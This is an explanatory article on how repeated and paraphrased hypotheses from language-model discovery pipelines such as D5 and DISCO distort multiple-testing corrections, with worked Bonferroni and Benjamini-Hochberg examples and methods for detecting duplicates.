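# Paraphrased and correlated hypotheses: removing duplicates and estimating the effective number of tests

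## Where overlapping hypotheses come from and how they are tested

In automated hypothesis generation, a language model writes short claims about how two collections of text differ, or about how an AI model behaves, and a statistical test checks each claim. The collections might be reviews of two airlines, or the answers that an old and a new version of a chatbot give to the same prompts. A typical claim is "model A apologises more often than model B". The method saves people from reading thousands of texts to find patterns, but the language model tends to describe the same pattern several times in different words, so a list of twenty findings may describe only six distinct patterns. The repetition also affects the statistics, because the usual corrections for running many tests depend on the number of tests.

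A *hypothesis* here is a plain-language claim that data can test. Its *predicate* is the part that is true or false of a single text, such as "contains an apology". Checking a predicate on every text in a sample gives a column of 0s and 1s, called the predicate's *denotation*. The columns for all the predicates form the *annotation matrix*, which has one row per text.

### Proposing, checking and testing

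Usually, a language model called the proposer is first given a few texts from each collection and asked to list differences between them. A second model, the validator, judges whether a predicate is true of a text, one pair at a time, and its judgments fill in the annotation matrix. A test then compares how often each predicate holds in each collection.

Suppose the validator finds an apology in 60 of 200 answers from model A and in 40 of 200 from model B, rates of 30% and 20%. The *null hypothesis* is that the claimed effect is absent, here that A apologises no more often than B. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If both models apologised 25% of the time, the gap between two samples of 200 would have a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043. The observed gap of 0.10 is 2.3 standard errors,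 which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.010. An analyst using a threshold of 0.05 would reject the null hypothesis and report a *discovery*. This kind of test treats each hypothesis separately, unlike a joint model that fits many predicates at once.

### The D5 system

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented D5, an early and unusually well-documented version of this pipeline, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. Its design is still recognisable in current work, although its models are long obsolete.

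A D5 user supplies two corpora, averaging about 17,000 texts each, and a sentence stating the goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. The system splits each corpus into an exploration half and a validation half. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, receives up to 25 texts from each exploration half at a time, starting with the texts that a classifier can most confidently assign to one corpus. Since a whole corpus doesn't fit into one prompt, the system builds new prompts from different texts until it has 60 hypotheses. It then rewrites comparisons as predicates, for example "sounds happier than those from Group B" as "sounds happy". The validator, a smaller model fine-tuned on human ratings, scores each predicate on the exploration texts. The system then uses a t-test, which compares two averages, to remove every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. It also runs the whole process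 with the corpora swapped.

On 675 problems this produced 3,296 outputs, about five per problem. If both directions yielded 60 proposals for each problem, there were about 81,000 candidates, and a filter at 0.001 would let through about 81 of them even if all were false. The true number could be higher, since the filter tested hypotheses on the same half of the data that had suggested them. A proposer can pick up chance patterns in its samples, and these still look real when tested on the same texts, so the validation half is there to catch them.

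Human checking on that half was expensive, so Zhong and colleagues hand-picked 21 outputs, partly because they were relevant and easy to judge and partly because they were likely to reach a small p-value. Crowdworkers rated each output on fewer than 200 texts, at a total cost of about $1,500. Thirteen outputs survived a correction for multiple testing, worked through below, that aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries under 10%. This result covers only the 21 tests and is very weak evidence about the other 3,275 outputs. For all 13, the validator had estimated a larger gap between the corpora than the human raters did, in one case 0.35 against 0.08.

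Zhong and colleagues report that the system sometimes returned the same finding twice on airline reviews. For example, one predicate was about staff with a rude, unprofessional attitude, and another was about rude and unhelpful staff. They acknowledge that their evaluation did not reward diversity.

### Why proposals repeat

Repeated sampling is the most obvious cause of overlap. D5's predecessor, described in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), also generated 60 hypotheses per problem. It drew ten random sets of texts from each of three pools and generated two completions for each set, so every hypothesis came from the same prompt as one other.

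Changing the sample texts does not remove the problem, because the prompts still share an instruction and a pair of corpora. If one difference between the corpora is large, it will be visible in nearly every sample. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a copy that had one extra instruction, to adopt a particular persona. Their proposer wrote one hypothesis for each of 35 groups of prompts on topics other than that persona. A second model then tried to identify from the hypothesis which model had written each held-out answer. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed after correction for multiple testing. According to an independent judge model, about 65% of the hypotheses (23 of 35) described the injected persona, and most of the rest described related but vaguer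 traits. The roughly 35 validated findings all came from one added instruction. None was a statistical false alarm, so a stricter threshold would not have removed the overlap.

The same experiment was run across 36 personas and four repetitions with little variation, so the result is not a quirk of one persona.

Two hypotheses can also describe the same pattern at different levels of detail. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using two kinds of proposer. One worked from written summaries of the differences between answers and produced the hypothesis that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The other worked from internal features of a separate reader model and produced the hypothesis that the newer version uses more Markdown table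 syntax, specifically the pipe and hyphen characters. Both describe the same increase in answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. An analyst who pools the output of several methods should expect many such pairs.

Selection also creates overlap that is harder to spot. Pope and colleagues point out that testing how well a hypothesis separates two models favours long statements that combine several cues, such as tone, stance and content. Two such statements may share one cue and differ in the rest.

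### How often they repeat

The most controlled measurements come from *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses three kinds of puzzle for which every correct hypothesis can be listed. The model proposes causal graphs that fit the results of some interventions, stacks of blocks that fit a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a table of inherited traits. For a puzzle with *N* correct answers, the researchers drew *N* proposals and calculated the share that did not repeat an earlier one. The table gives this share at the hardest setting of each puzzle.

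| Model | Causal graphs | Block stacks | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 95.2% | 48.9% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.0% | 81.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 66.7% | 14.3% |

Duplicates were the most common type of failure, ahead of malformed or incorrect answers. The figures for duplicates in the formulas column may be too low, because Chen and colleagues merged only simple rearrangements, such as "x and y" with "y and x", so two formulas that agree on every input could still count as different.

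The paper is ambiguous about whether a model could see its earlier proposals. It describes independent draws from a fixed prompt, but its formulas include the history in the model's input. GPT-5's results suggest that it did see the history. The hardest block puzzle has 27 correct answers, and 27 independent draws from them would on average yield at most 1 − (26/27)^27, or 64%, distinct answers. GPT-5 gave only correct answers, and 98.8% of them were distinct. A pipeline that sends separate prompts without history would therefore probably produce more repetition than the top rows of the table suggest.

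Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) also support this in *NoveltyBench*. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 open-ended requests and used a trained classifier to group answers that would serve a reader in the same way. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Paraphrasing the prompt barely increased diversity, but when three tested models were shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one, they roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers. The models date from 2024, and the requests were for things like riddles and car recommendations.

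Switching models reduces overlap, but less than one might hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, and the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Still, in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), two answers from the same model were more alike than two from different models on all 390 prompts.

For research ideas and hypotheses proper, the figures are scattered:

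- In an early side experiment on clusters of Wikipedia text, Zhong and colleagues found that about a third of the valid machine-written hypotheses were variations on another valid one.
- *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot in which Claude Haiku wrote one research direction for each of 24 researchers. Merging near-duplicates left 22 groups.
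- Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, measured a duplicate rate of 2.2% among raw ideas from a small 3-billion-parameter model. After the model had refined all the ideas, the rate was 23.8%.

The low figures come from settings where each prompt had its own context, or where only near-identical wording counted as a duplicate. Zhang used a similarity cut-off of 0.82 between numerical representations of the texts, and a different cut-off would have given a different rate. The rise after refinement matters for pipelines that, like D5's, rewrite proposals before testing them. No rate in this literature transfers safely to a new analysis, so analysts have to measure repetition in their own proposals.

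### Four kinds of overlap

"Duplicate" covers several relations between hypotheses, which need different treatment. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues used some of these distinctions to grade their system's output against human descriptions, and three of the pairs below come from their grading scale.

| Kind | Example pair | Denotations |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "is related to sports" / "is about sports" | Identical, apart from checking errors |
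| Entailment | "is about a sports team" / "is about sports" | Every 1 in the narrower column is also a 1 in the broader |
| Partial overlap | "mentions hidden fees" / "mentions a charge for carry-on bags" | Some shared 1s, and some that belong to one column only |
| Different meanings that occur together | "people need shelter" / "there is an earthquake" | Similar in this sample, perhaps not in another |

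The earthquake pair shows that measuring how far two hypotheses' columns agree cannot settle whether the hypotheses mean the same thing. The columns might match exactly in a set of news reports about one disaster but would differ in reports about housing.

Rating errors can also make distinct hypotheses look more alike. The D5 team warned its crowdworkers about a halo effect, in which a rater marks a predicate as true because a related one is. In their example, a review praises the staff and calls the flight enjoyable but doesn't mention breakfast, so the predicate "mentions that the breakfast is good on the airline" should be marked false. If a careless rater, human or machine, marks it true in such cases, the ratings for the breakfast predicate will resemble those for "likes the flight".

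### Error rates and the two standard corrections

At a threshold of 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false discovery. With 60 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the expected number of false discoveries is three, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests is the *family-wise error rate*.

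The *Bonferroni correction* controls this rate by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, *m*. With 60 tests the threshold becomes 0.05/60 ≈ 0.0008, and the earlier apology result (p = 0.010) no longer counts as a discovery. If each of *m* tests has at most a 0.05/*m* chance of a false discovery, the chance that any of them produces one is at most the sum, 0.05. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. Pope and colleagues calculated that detecting a moderate difference between two models 80% of the time takes 144 judged texts for a single test at 0.05, and 412 at the Bonferroni threshold for 135 hypotheses.

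Many exploratory analyses can tolerate a few mistakes in a long list. The *false discovery proportion* is the share of reported discoveries that are false in one analysis, or zero if none are reported. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of this proportion. A rate of 10% means that the proportion averages 10% over many repetitions of the analysis, but it can be higher in any particular list.

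The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, keeps this rate at or below a chosen level *q* when the tests are independent. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank *i* with (*i*/*m*) × *q*, finds the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and reports that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The 21 human-checked D5 hypotheses make a convenient example, with *q* = 0.10 and some of the published p-values:

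| Rank | Predicate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mentions children or family | 0.00001 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| 7 | has an informal tone | 0.0024 | 0.0048 | 0.0333 |
| 8 | involves physical activity | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | 0.0381 |
| 12 | contains business keywords | 0.0289 | 0.0048 | 0.0571 |
| 13 | mentions disasters and crimes | 0.0703 | 0.0048 | 0.0619 |

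Bonferroni at a family-wise error rate of 10% keeps seven hypotheses, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps twelve. Zhong and colleagues reported thirteen, but the thirteenth p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit, and no values for the eight unpublished p-values would make the procedure keep exactly thirteen. The extra finding is also the weakest, a gap of 0.03 between headlines from two years.

Both corrections depend on what the analyst counts as one family of tests. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of how assigned personas change language models' exam answers, reports five significant differences from 720 tests. Two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction based on the number of tests within each group of personas. Correcting for all 720 tests together would have been stricter.

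Neither correction uses the wording of the hypotheses, so the two complaints about rude airline staff would count as two tests and, if both passed, as two discoveries.

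## What repeated hypotheses do to error rates and counts

Two hypotheses can overlap in meaning, as paraphrases do, and their tests can be *dependent*, which means that the result of one changes the probabilities for the other. Dependence arises mainly when the tests use the same texts. It affects how often errors occur and whether they occur together, while the meaning of the hypotheses determines how many separate findings a list contains.

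### Same meaning, same texts

Suppose an analyst tests ten paraphrases of one false claim, that model A apologises more often than model B, each at the 0.05 level. If the validator checks all ten on the same texts and gives them identical denotations, all ten p-values are equal, and the chance of at least one false discovery is 5%. If the analyst instead draws fresh texts for each paraphrase, the tests are independent, and that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

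The average number of false discoveries is 0.5 per analysis on both shared and fresh texts. On shared texts, 5% of analyses contain ten errors and the rest contain none. On fresh texts, about 40% of analyses contain at least one error, usually just one.

Real paraphrases tend to fall between these extremes, because a validator's output differs slightly between wordings. Suppose each predicate holds for a quarter of 400 texts, and any two of the ten columns differ on about 15 texts. Any two columns then have a correlation of 0.9, and so do their test results. The chance of at least one false discovery is about 12%.

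Which case applies depends on the pipeline. D5 checks all its hypotheses on the same texts, so paraphrases pass or fail nearly together. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DISCO, a Google DeepMind system that looks for patterns in a generative model's behaviour. In each round, DISCO writes a new batch of 20 to 50 prompts for one hypothesis, so two paraphrases would get separate samples and separate chances to pass by luck. DISCO discourages such repeats by instructing its proposer not to simply try "classic burritos" after a success with "classic tacos".

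Hypotheses with different meanings can have dependent tests too, like the predicates about shelter and earthquakes in reports on a single disaster.

| | Same texts for every test | Fresh texts for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Nearly identical results | Separate chances of error |
| Different meanings | Correlated results if the predicates occur together | Separate chances of error |

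### The cost under Bonferroni

With five distinct hypotheses and a family-wise error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01. If the proposer writes each hypothesis in eight wordings, there are 40 tests and the threshold drops to 0.00125. In the apology example, with 200 answers per model, the gap needed for a discovery would rise from about 10 percentage points to about 13. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, the analyst would need about 50% more texts.

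If the wordings share their texts and have identical denotations, this extra strictness is unnecessary. There are only five different results, so the chance of a false discovery is at most 5 × 0.00125, or about 0.6%, when the analyst was willing to accept 5%. The strictness is necessary on fresh texts. If all 40 null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false discovery is then 1 − (1 − 0.00125)^40, or 4.9%, very close to the 5% the analyst accepted.

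Repeated wordings also make the threshold stricter for hypotheses that the proposer wrote only once. If one claim appears in 36 wordings and four other claims appear in one wording each, there are again 40 tests, and the threshold is 0.00125 for all five claims.

### The opposite effect under Benjamini-Hochberg

Repetition can make the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure more lenient. In an example with 20 distinct hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, one hypothesis is true and has a tiny p-value, a second has p = 0.012, and the other 18 have p-values above 0.5. The second hypothesis has rank 2, so its limit is (2/20) × 0.10 = 0.010. Its p-value is just above that limit, so the procedure does not reject its null.

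If the proposer had written the true hypothesis in ten wordings, all with the same tiny p-value, the list would have 29 *strings*, meaning hypotheses counted as written. The second hypothesis would move to rank 11, its limit would become (11/29) × 0.10 = 0.038, and it would pass even though the evidence for it had not changed.

| | True hypothesis written once | Written twice | Written ten times |
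|---|---|---|---|
| Strings tested | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| Rank of the second hypothesis | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Its limit | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Does p = 0.012 pass? | No | Yes | Yes |
| False share of strings, if it is false | 0 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 11 |
| False share of distinct findings, if it is false | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

A single extra paraphrase is enough for the second hypothesis to pass. Each copy of the true hypothesis adds one to the number of tests and one to the rank of every hypothesis below it. Near the top of a list, the change in rank has the larger effect, so the limit rises. With enough copies, the limit for the second hypothesis approaches 0.10, as if the analyst had tested it alone at that level.

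Copies can also raise the average error rate among distinct findings. Suppose the true hypothesis always passes, and the other 19 are all false claims with independent tests. Without copies, the false discovery rate is 19/20 of 10%, or 9.5%. With ten copies of the true hypothesis, the rate among strings is 19/29 of 10%, or 6.6%, which is still below the 10% target. However, any false claim with a p-value below 0.038 now passes, and the chance that at least one of the 19 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.038)^19, or about 52%. Whenever that happens, at least half of the distinct findings are false. The false discovery rate among distinct findings is therefore at least 26%, well above the target.

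Copies of a weak hypothesis make the limits stricter instead. If the proposer had written ten versions of one of the hypotheses with p above 0.5, the limit at rank 2 would have dropped to (2/29) × 0.10 = 0.007. But proposers probably repeat large, real differences most often, so the limits are more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

Removing redundant discoveries after testing can raise the share that are false. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) discusses tests of whether a genetic marker is associated with each of about 20,000 disease codes, where specific diseases sit below broader categories. Researchers often apply Benjamini-Hochberg to all the codes and then keep only the most specific discoveries. In a toy example, this doubles the share of false discoveries from 1/6 to 1/3. Broad categories are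 more likely to contain a real association, so researchers tend to remove true discoveries. Merging paraphrases after testing has the same effect if the true findings have many wordings and the false ones have few.

Katsevich and colleagues modify the procedure so that it accounts for the later merging when it sets the threshold. Family-wise error control needs no such change, because shortening a list that contains no false discoveries cannot introduce one.

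### Many discoveries from one error

In the extreme case, 20 hypotheses are all paraphrases of one false claim and have identical denotations, so their p-values are equal. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit at rank 20 is (20/20) × 0.10 = 0.10, so the procedure reports all 20 if the common p-value is at most 0.10 and none otherwise. Because the null hypothesis is true, the probability of reporting all 20 is 10%. The false discovery proportion is 1 in those analyses and 0 in the rest, so its average is 10%, which matches the target rate.

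With 20 unrelated false claims, the proportion of false discoveries would also be either 0 or 1, because any discovery would be false. But an analysis with any false discoveries would usually report just one, whereas with the 20 copies it reports all 20. Bonferroni with the same 10% target would use a threshold of 0.005 and report the 20 copies in only 0.5% of analyses.

The effect is easier to miss in a list that mixes true and false hypotheses. Suppose a list contains ten distinct real differences, which always pass, and ten false strings. The table compares the case where the false strings are unrelated claims with independent tests to the case where they are paraphrases of one claim with identical denotations.

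| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | Ten unrelated false claims | Ten paraphrases of one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 5% | 5% |
| Analyses with no false discovery | 57% | 90% |
| Analyses in which half the reported strings are false | Practically none | 10% |

An analyst who knows only the false discovery rate cannot tell these situations apart. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid under a form of positive dependence, which includes exact copies. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) notes that results can still vary greatly when the dependence is strong. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) points out that the condition does not limit how strong the dependence can be. As dependence increases, the average proportion of false discoveries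 may hardly change while its variance grows. Even weak dependence can change the variance, according to work cited in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026). *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) concludes that controlling the rate is meaningful only when the proportion in a single analysis is usually close to it. This is often not the case when large groups of paraphrases are tested on the same texts.

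The number of false discoveries can vary widely between biological datasets. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) analysed about 610,000 datasets, some simulated and some made from real measurements. In most of their experiments they left no real differences to find, for example by assigning samples to groups at random. In one set of 10,000 datasets, each with measurements of about 65 substances in urine, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% reported nothing in about 96% of the datasets. In the rest, it sometimes reported about 85% of the substances, or roughly 55 false discoveries in one analysis.

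Kanduri and colleagues warn against concluding from 55 discoveries that at least some must be true. Correlation made the number of false discoveries more variable under every correction they examined. Benjamini-Hochberg amplified this effect because its p-value cutoffs loosen as more p-values become small, and correlated p-values become small together.

They suggest two checks on a surprisingly long list of discoveries, both of which take little work once an analyst has an annotation matrix. The first is to look at the correlations among the discoveries. The second is to shuffle the labels that say which collection each text came from, repeat the tests many times, and see how often equally long lists appear. The validator doesn't have to reread the texts, since shuffling the labels leaves the 0s and 1s unchanged. If the shuffled data produce 20 or more discoveries in 4% of repetitions, a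 list of 20 is modest evidence of a real difference between the collections and shouldn't be counted as twenty pieces of evidence. The proposer must not have seen the texts used in this check, or the comparison will be biased in favor of the real labels.

### Why agreement between paraphrases is not replication

Testing paraphrases of one hypothesis can make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Suppose each of ten paraphrases has p = 0.04. Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining the p-values of independent tests, would give a combined p-value of about 0.0000015. If the ten columns are identical, the correct value is still 0.04, because the ten results contain only one sample's worth of evidence. If that sample happened to include unusually many apologies from model A, every paraphrase will reflect it.

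Testing each paraphrase on fresh texts provides new evidence if the analyst considers all the results. For a false claim, the chance that three or more of ten independent tests pass at 0.05 is only about 1%. An analyst who reports the claim as soon as any test passes ignores the other results and accepts the 40% error rate calculated earlier. Pooling all the texts and testing one wording once would be simpler.

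New texts don't correct annotation mistakes. Suppose both models apologise in 20% of answers, but the validator also counts the word "unfortunately" as an apology, and the word appears in a further 10% of model A's answers. Every paraphrase of the hypothesis may then show 30% for model A and 20% for model B. With 2,000 new answers per model, the gap would be more than seven standard errors, and the false conclusion would look stronger than before.

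Human annotators can make shared errors too. One of D5's discoveries was that women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments. Zhong and colleagues caution that crowdworkers who associate women's activities with family could produce this result through their ratings alone. Rewording the predicate as "talks about relatives" would not remove that association.

A replication has to change the thing that might have gone wrong. New texts address an unlucky sample, and a different annotator, or people checking a sample of the labels by hand, can expose a misreading. Madras and colleagues retested each discovery on 100 new prompts, which checks whether it arose by chance. This mattered a great deal for methods that did no statistical testing of their own. One such method, which asked the target model to describe its own behaviour, produced an average of 7.5 hypotheses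 per run on the text tasks, and only about one of them held up. But the same model searched for the patterns and ran the retests, so a consistent misreading could survive them.

Paraphrases are still useful for checking whether a result depends on wording. If "contains an apology" passes and "says sorry" fails on the same texts, the analyst can compare the two columns to find the texts the validator judged differently, and read them.

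### What to count

The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so before running the tests an analyst has to decide whether one discovery means a string, a duplicate group or a behaviour. A *behaviour* here is the underlying tendency in a model or dataset that makes the hypotheses true, and a single behaviour can show up in several duplicate groups with different meanings.

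Suppose an analysis of a chatbot reports twelve strings. Six are wordings of "apologises more often", three of "hedges more often" and two of "thanks the user more often". The last is "mentions prices more often", which is false. The first three differences all come from one new instruction to be polite.

| Unit | Discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|
| String | 12 | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| Duplicate group | 4 | 1 in 4 (25%) |
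| Behaviour | 2 | 1 in 2 (50%) |

All three rows correctly describe the same output, but only the first meets a limit of 10% false discoveries.

The default is to count strings, usually because nobody has chosen a unit. The D5 totals given earlier are string counts. Madras and colleagues define their false discovery rate as a share of hypotheses, but in a simulation with known behaviours they also measure coverage, the share of behaviours for which a method makes at least one discovery. Ten discoveries of one behaviour add ten to the denominator of the false discovery proportion but only one to the number of behaviours covered. Their experiments with real generative models have no complete list of true behaviours, so there they count hypotheses that pass the retest. DISCO averages about seven of these per run on the text tasks, and several could describe the same tendency.

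A correction applied to one unit may not control the error rate for another. Some genetics studies test every variant against many traits, then report a list of variants. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) finds that applying Benjamini-Hochberg to all the tests together does not control the false discovery rate among the reported variants. The false share can be very high among variants linked to just one trait. These variants resemble the second hypothesis in the 29-string example, which passed because paraphrases of a well-supported hypothesis filled the ranks above it. An analyst reading a list of text hypotheses should be similarly wary of a finding that appears once, with a middling p-value, below a large group of paraphrases.

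The unit of counting can also change which method looks best. *Analyzing genome-wide association studies with an FDR controlling modification* (2014) compared several methods on simulated data with known causes, where neighbouring variants were strongly correlated. Counting each cluster of correlated false positives once, instead of counting every variant, favoured two of the methods. Comparisons between hypothesis generators have the same weakness, because a system that repeats its best finding thirty times will score well when every valid string counts.

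The right unit depends on how people will use the number. If a person has to read and check every output, the number of strings measures the workload. A statement such as "the new version differs from the old one in four ways" is about duplicate groups, and most reports make statements of this kind. The number of separate side effects a training change had is a count of behaviours, which text data alone rarely reveal. In the persona experiment described earlier, the researchers could trace most of the hypotheses to one cause only because they had added the persona themselves.

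Family-wise error control is valid whether the analyst reports strings or groups. If the strings in a group mean the same thing, the group is false exactly when they are, so a list with no false strings has no false groups. The choice does matter for controlling the false discovery rate, and an analyst who plans to report groups needs a rule for forming them that doesn't depend on which hypotheses turned out to be significant.

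## Deciding whether two hypotheses say the same thing

Grouping duplicates requires a way to decide whether any two hypotheses count as the same. An analyst can compare their wordings numerically, ask a language model whether they are equivalent, or check whether their predicates are true of the same texts. The first two methods use only the hypotheses, while the third also uses the dataset and can give a very different result.

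### Similarity of text embeddings

An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, and tends to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The usual measure of closeness between two lists is *cosine similarity*. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and treats each list as an arrow in space, dividing the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The arrows for (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows pointing the same way score 1. The analyst counts pairs that score above a chosen threshold as duplicates.

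This is the cheapest method. Sixty hypotheses need 60 runs of a small model, and comparing all 1,770 pairs is simple arithmetic.

The typical error of embedding similarity is to merge hypotheses that share most of their words but differ in one that changes the meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to the negation, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly identical in meaning, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair about 23% of the time.

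Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may preserve the meaning and replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a system meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction, and found that it missed all 56 such changes. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. The system's scores were least reliable for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and for changed quantities.

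Comparative hypotheses are especially prone to this error. "Model A apologises more often than model B" and "model B apologises more often than model A" contain the same words but make opposite claims. Embedding only the predicates and recording the direction separately solves that problem, but "cites a source" and "does not cite a source" would still have similar embeddings.

Frias also tested five thresholds, taken from real software and vendor advice, on nine embedding setups. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, was never above 0.70, and its median was 0.525, where guessing would give 0.5. The embeddings do contain some information that distinguishes paraphrases from reversals. When both shared equally many words with the original, the two best setups scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. These test sets had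 only ten pairs per condition, so the figures are rough.

A threshold that works for one embedding model may be useless for another. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) fitted thresholds for five models on one task and got values from 0.25 to 0.77. The right value also depends on how fine a distinction the analyst needs. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system that splits texts into separate claims, uses 0.92 because at 0.80 "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" could count as duplicates.

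### Equivalence judged by a language model

A language model can read both hypotheses and say whether they are equivalent. A closely related method tests whether one hypothesis *entails* the other, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict rule under which two texts share a meaning only if each entails the other. Checking both directions also identifies pairs in which one claim is narrower than the other.

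The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Sixty hypotheses need 1,770 equivalence judgements or 3,540 entailment checks, and 600 need about 360,000 entailment checks. Embeddings can reduce this number. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) checks each claim only against its nearest neighbours by embedding. With ten neighbours each, 60 hypotheses would need 1,200 entailment checks. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) sends a pair of questions to a language model only if their similarity is above 0.8. The first filter should be loose, because the later check can reject a negation that passes it but cannot recover a paraphrase that it removes.

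D5 could express a known correct answer in different words, so Zhong and colleagues used Claude v1.3 to judge equivalence on a benchmark of 300 synthetic problems. They showed it six example pairs labelled equivalent, similar or irrelevant. "German" and "Deutsch" were equivalent, "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" were similar, and "Korean" and "Japanese" were irrelevant. With Claude as the judge, the best version of D5 gave an answer equivalent to the known one on 27% of the problems, compared with 23% when an OpenAI model was the judge. Counting similar answers as correct made a much larger difference than changing the judge, raising the figure to 53%.

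*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the three labels into a surface score, with GPT-4 rating two predicates as similar in meaning (1), related (0.5) or irrelevant (0). *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses a similar scale, scoring a machine-written theory against the true one as 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaging three ratings. The middle score is a problem for grouping because it covers narrower claims, partial overlaps and merely neighbouring topics.

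### How accurate the judges are

On standard benchmarks, language models have no clear advantage over embeddings. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.2 at classifying pairs of texts, and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.5. Language models do better when researchers construct pairs that differ in one important detail.

Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, using machine-written hypotheses about biological mechanisms. Each hypothesis describes a chain of causes that leads to an observed result. The researchers reworded some hypotheses without changing the chain and replaced the first cause in others. They also varied the judge's *rubric*, the written criteria for what counts as the same mechanism.

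| Method | Reworded pairs called different | Pairs with a new first cause called different |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word overlap | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.77 | 0% | 8% |
| Language model, no rubric | 0% | 38% |
| Language model, rubric | 0% | 83% |
| Language model, rubric applied step by step | 0% | 96% |

The rubric stated that a different first cause makes a different mechanism, so the improvement shows that the judge can apply a definition when given one. The judge missed replaced middle steps much more often, labeling only 13% of those pairs different with the rubric and 21% with the step-by-step version. Swapping the order of the two hypotheses in the prompt changed 5.6% of the verdicts on constructed pairs. Three judge models agreed on at least 96% of the pairs from real output, but they could share the same mistakes.

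A few studies have checked merged pairs by hand. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising findings, asks a model several times whether two hypotheses are equivalent and merges them if more than 70% of the answers are yes. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports that people confirmed 91% of 120 merged pairs. These pairs all came from within groups of merged hypotheses, so the check could not reveal missed duplicates. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment model on short answers and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a larger entailment model was 94% accurate, also on short answers, and that most of its errors were failures to merge equivalent answers.

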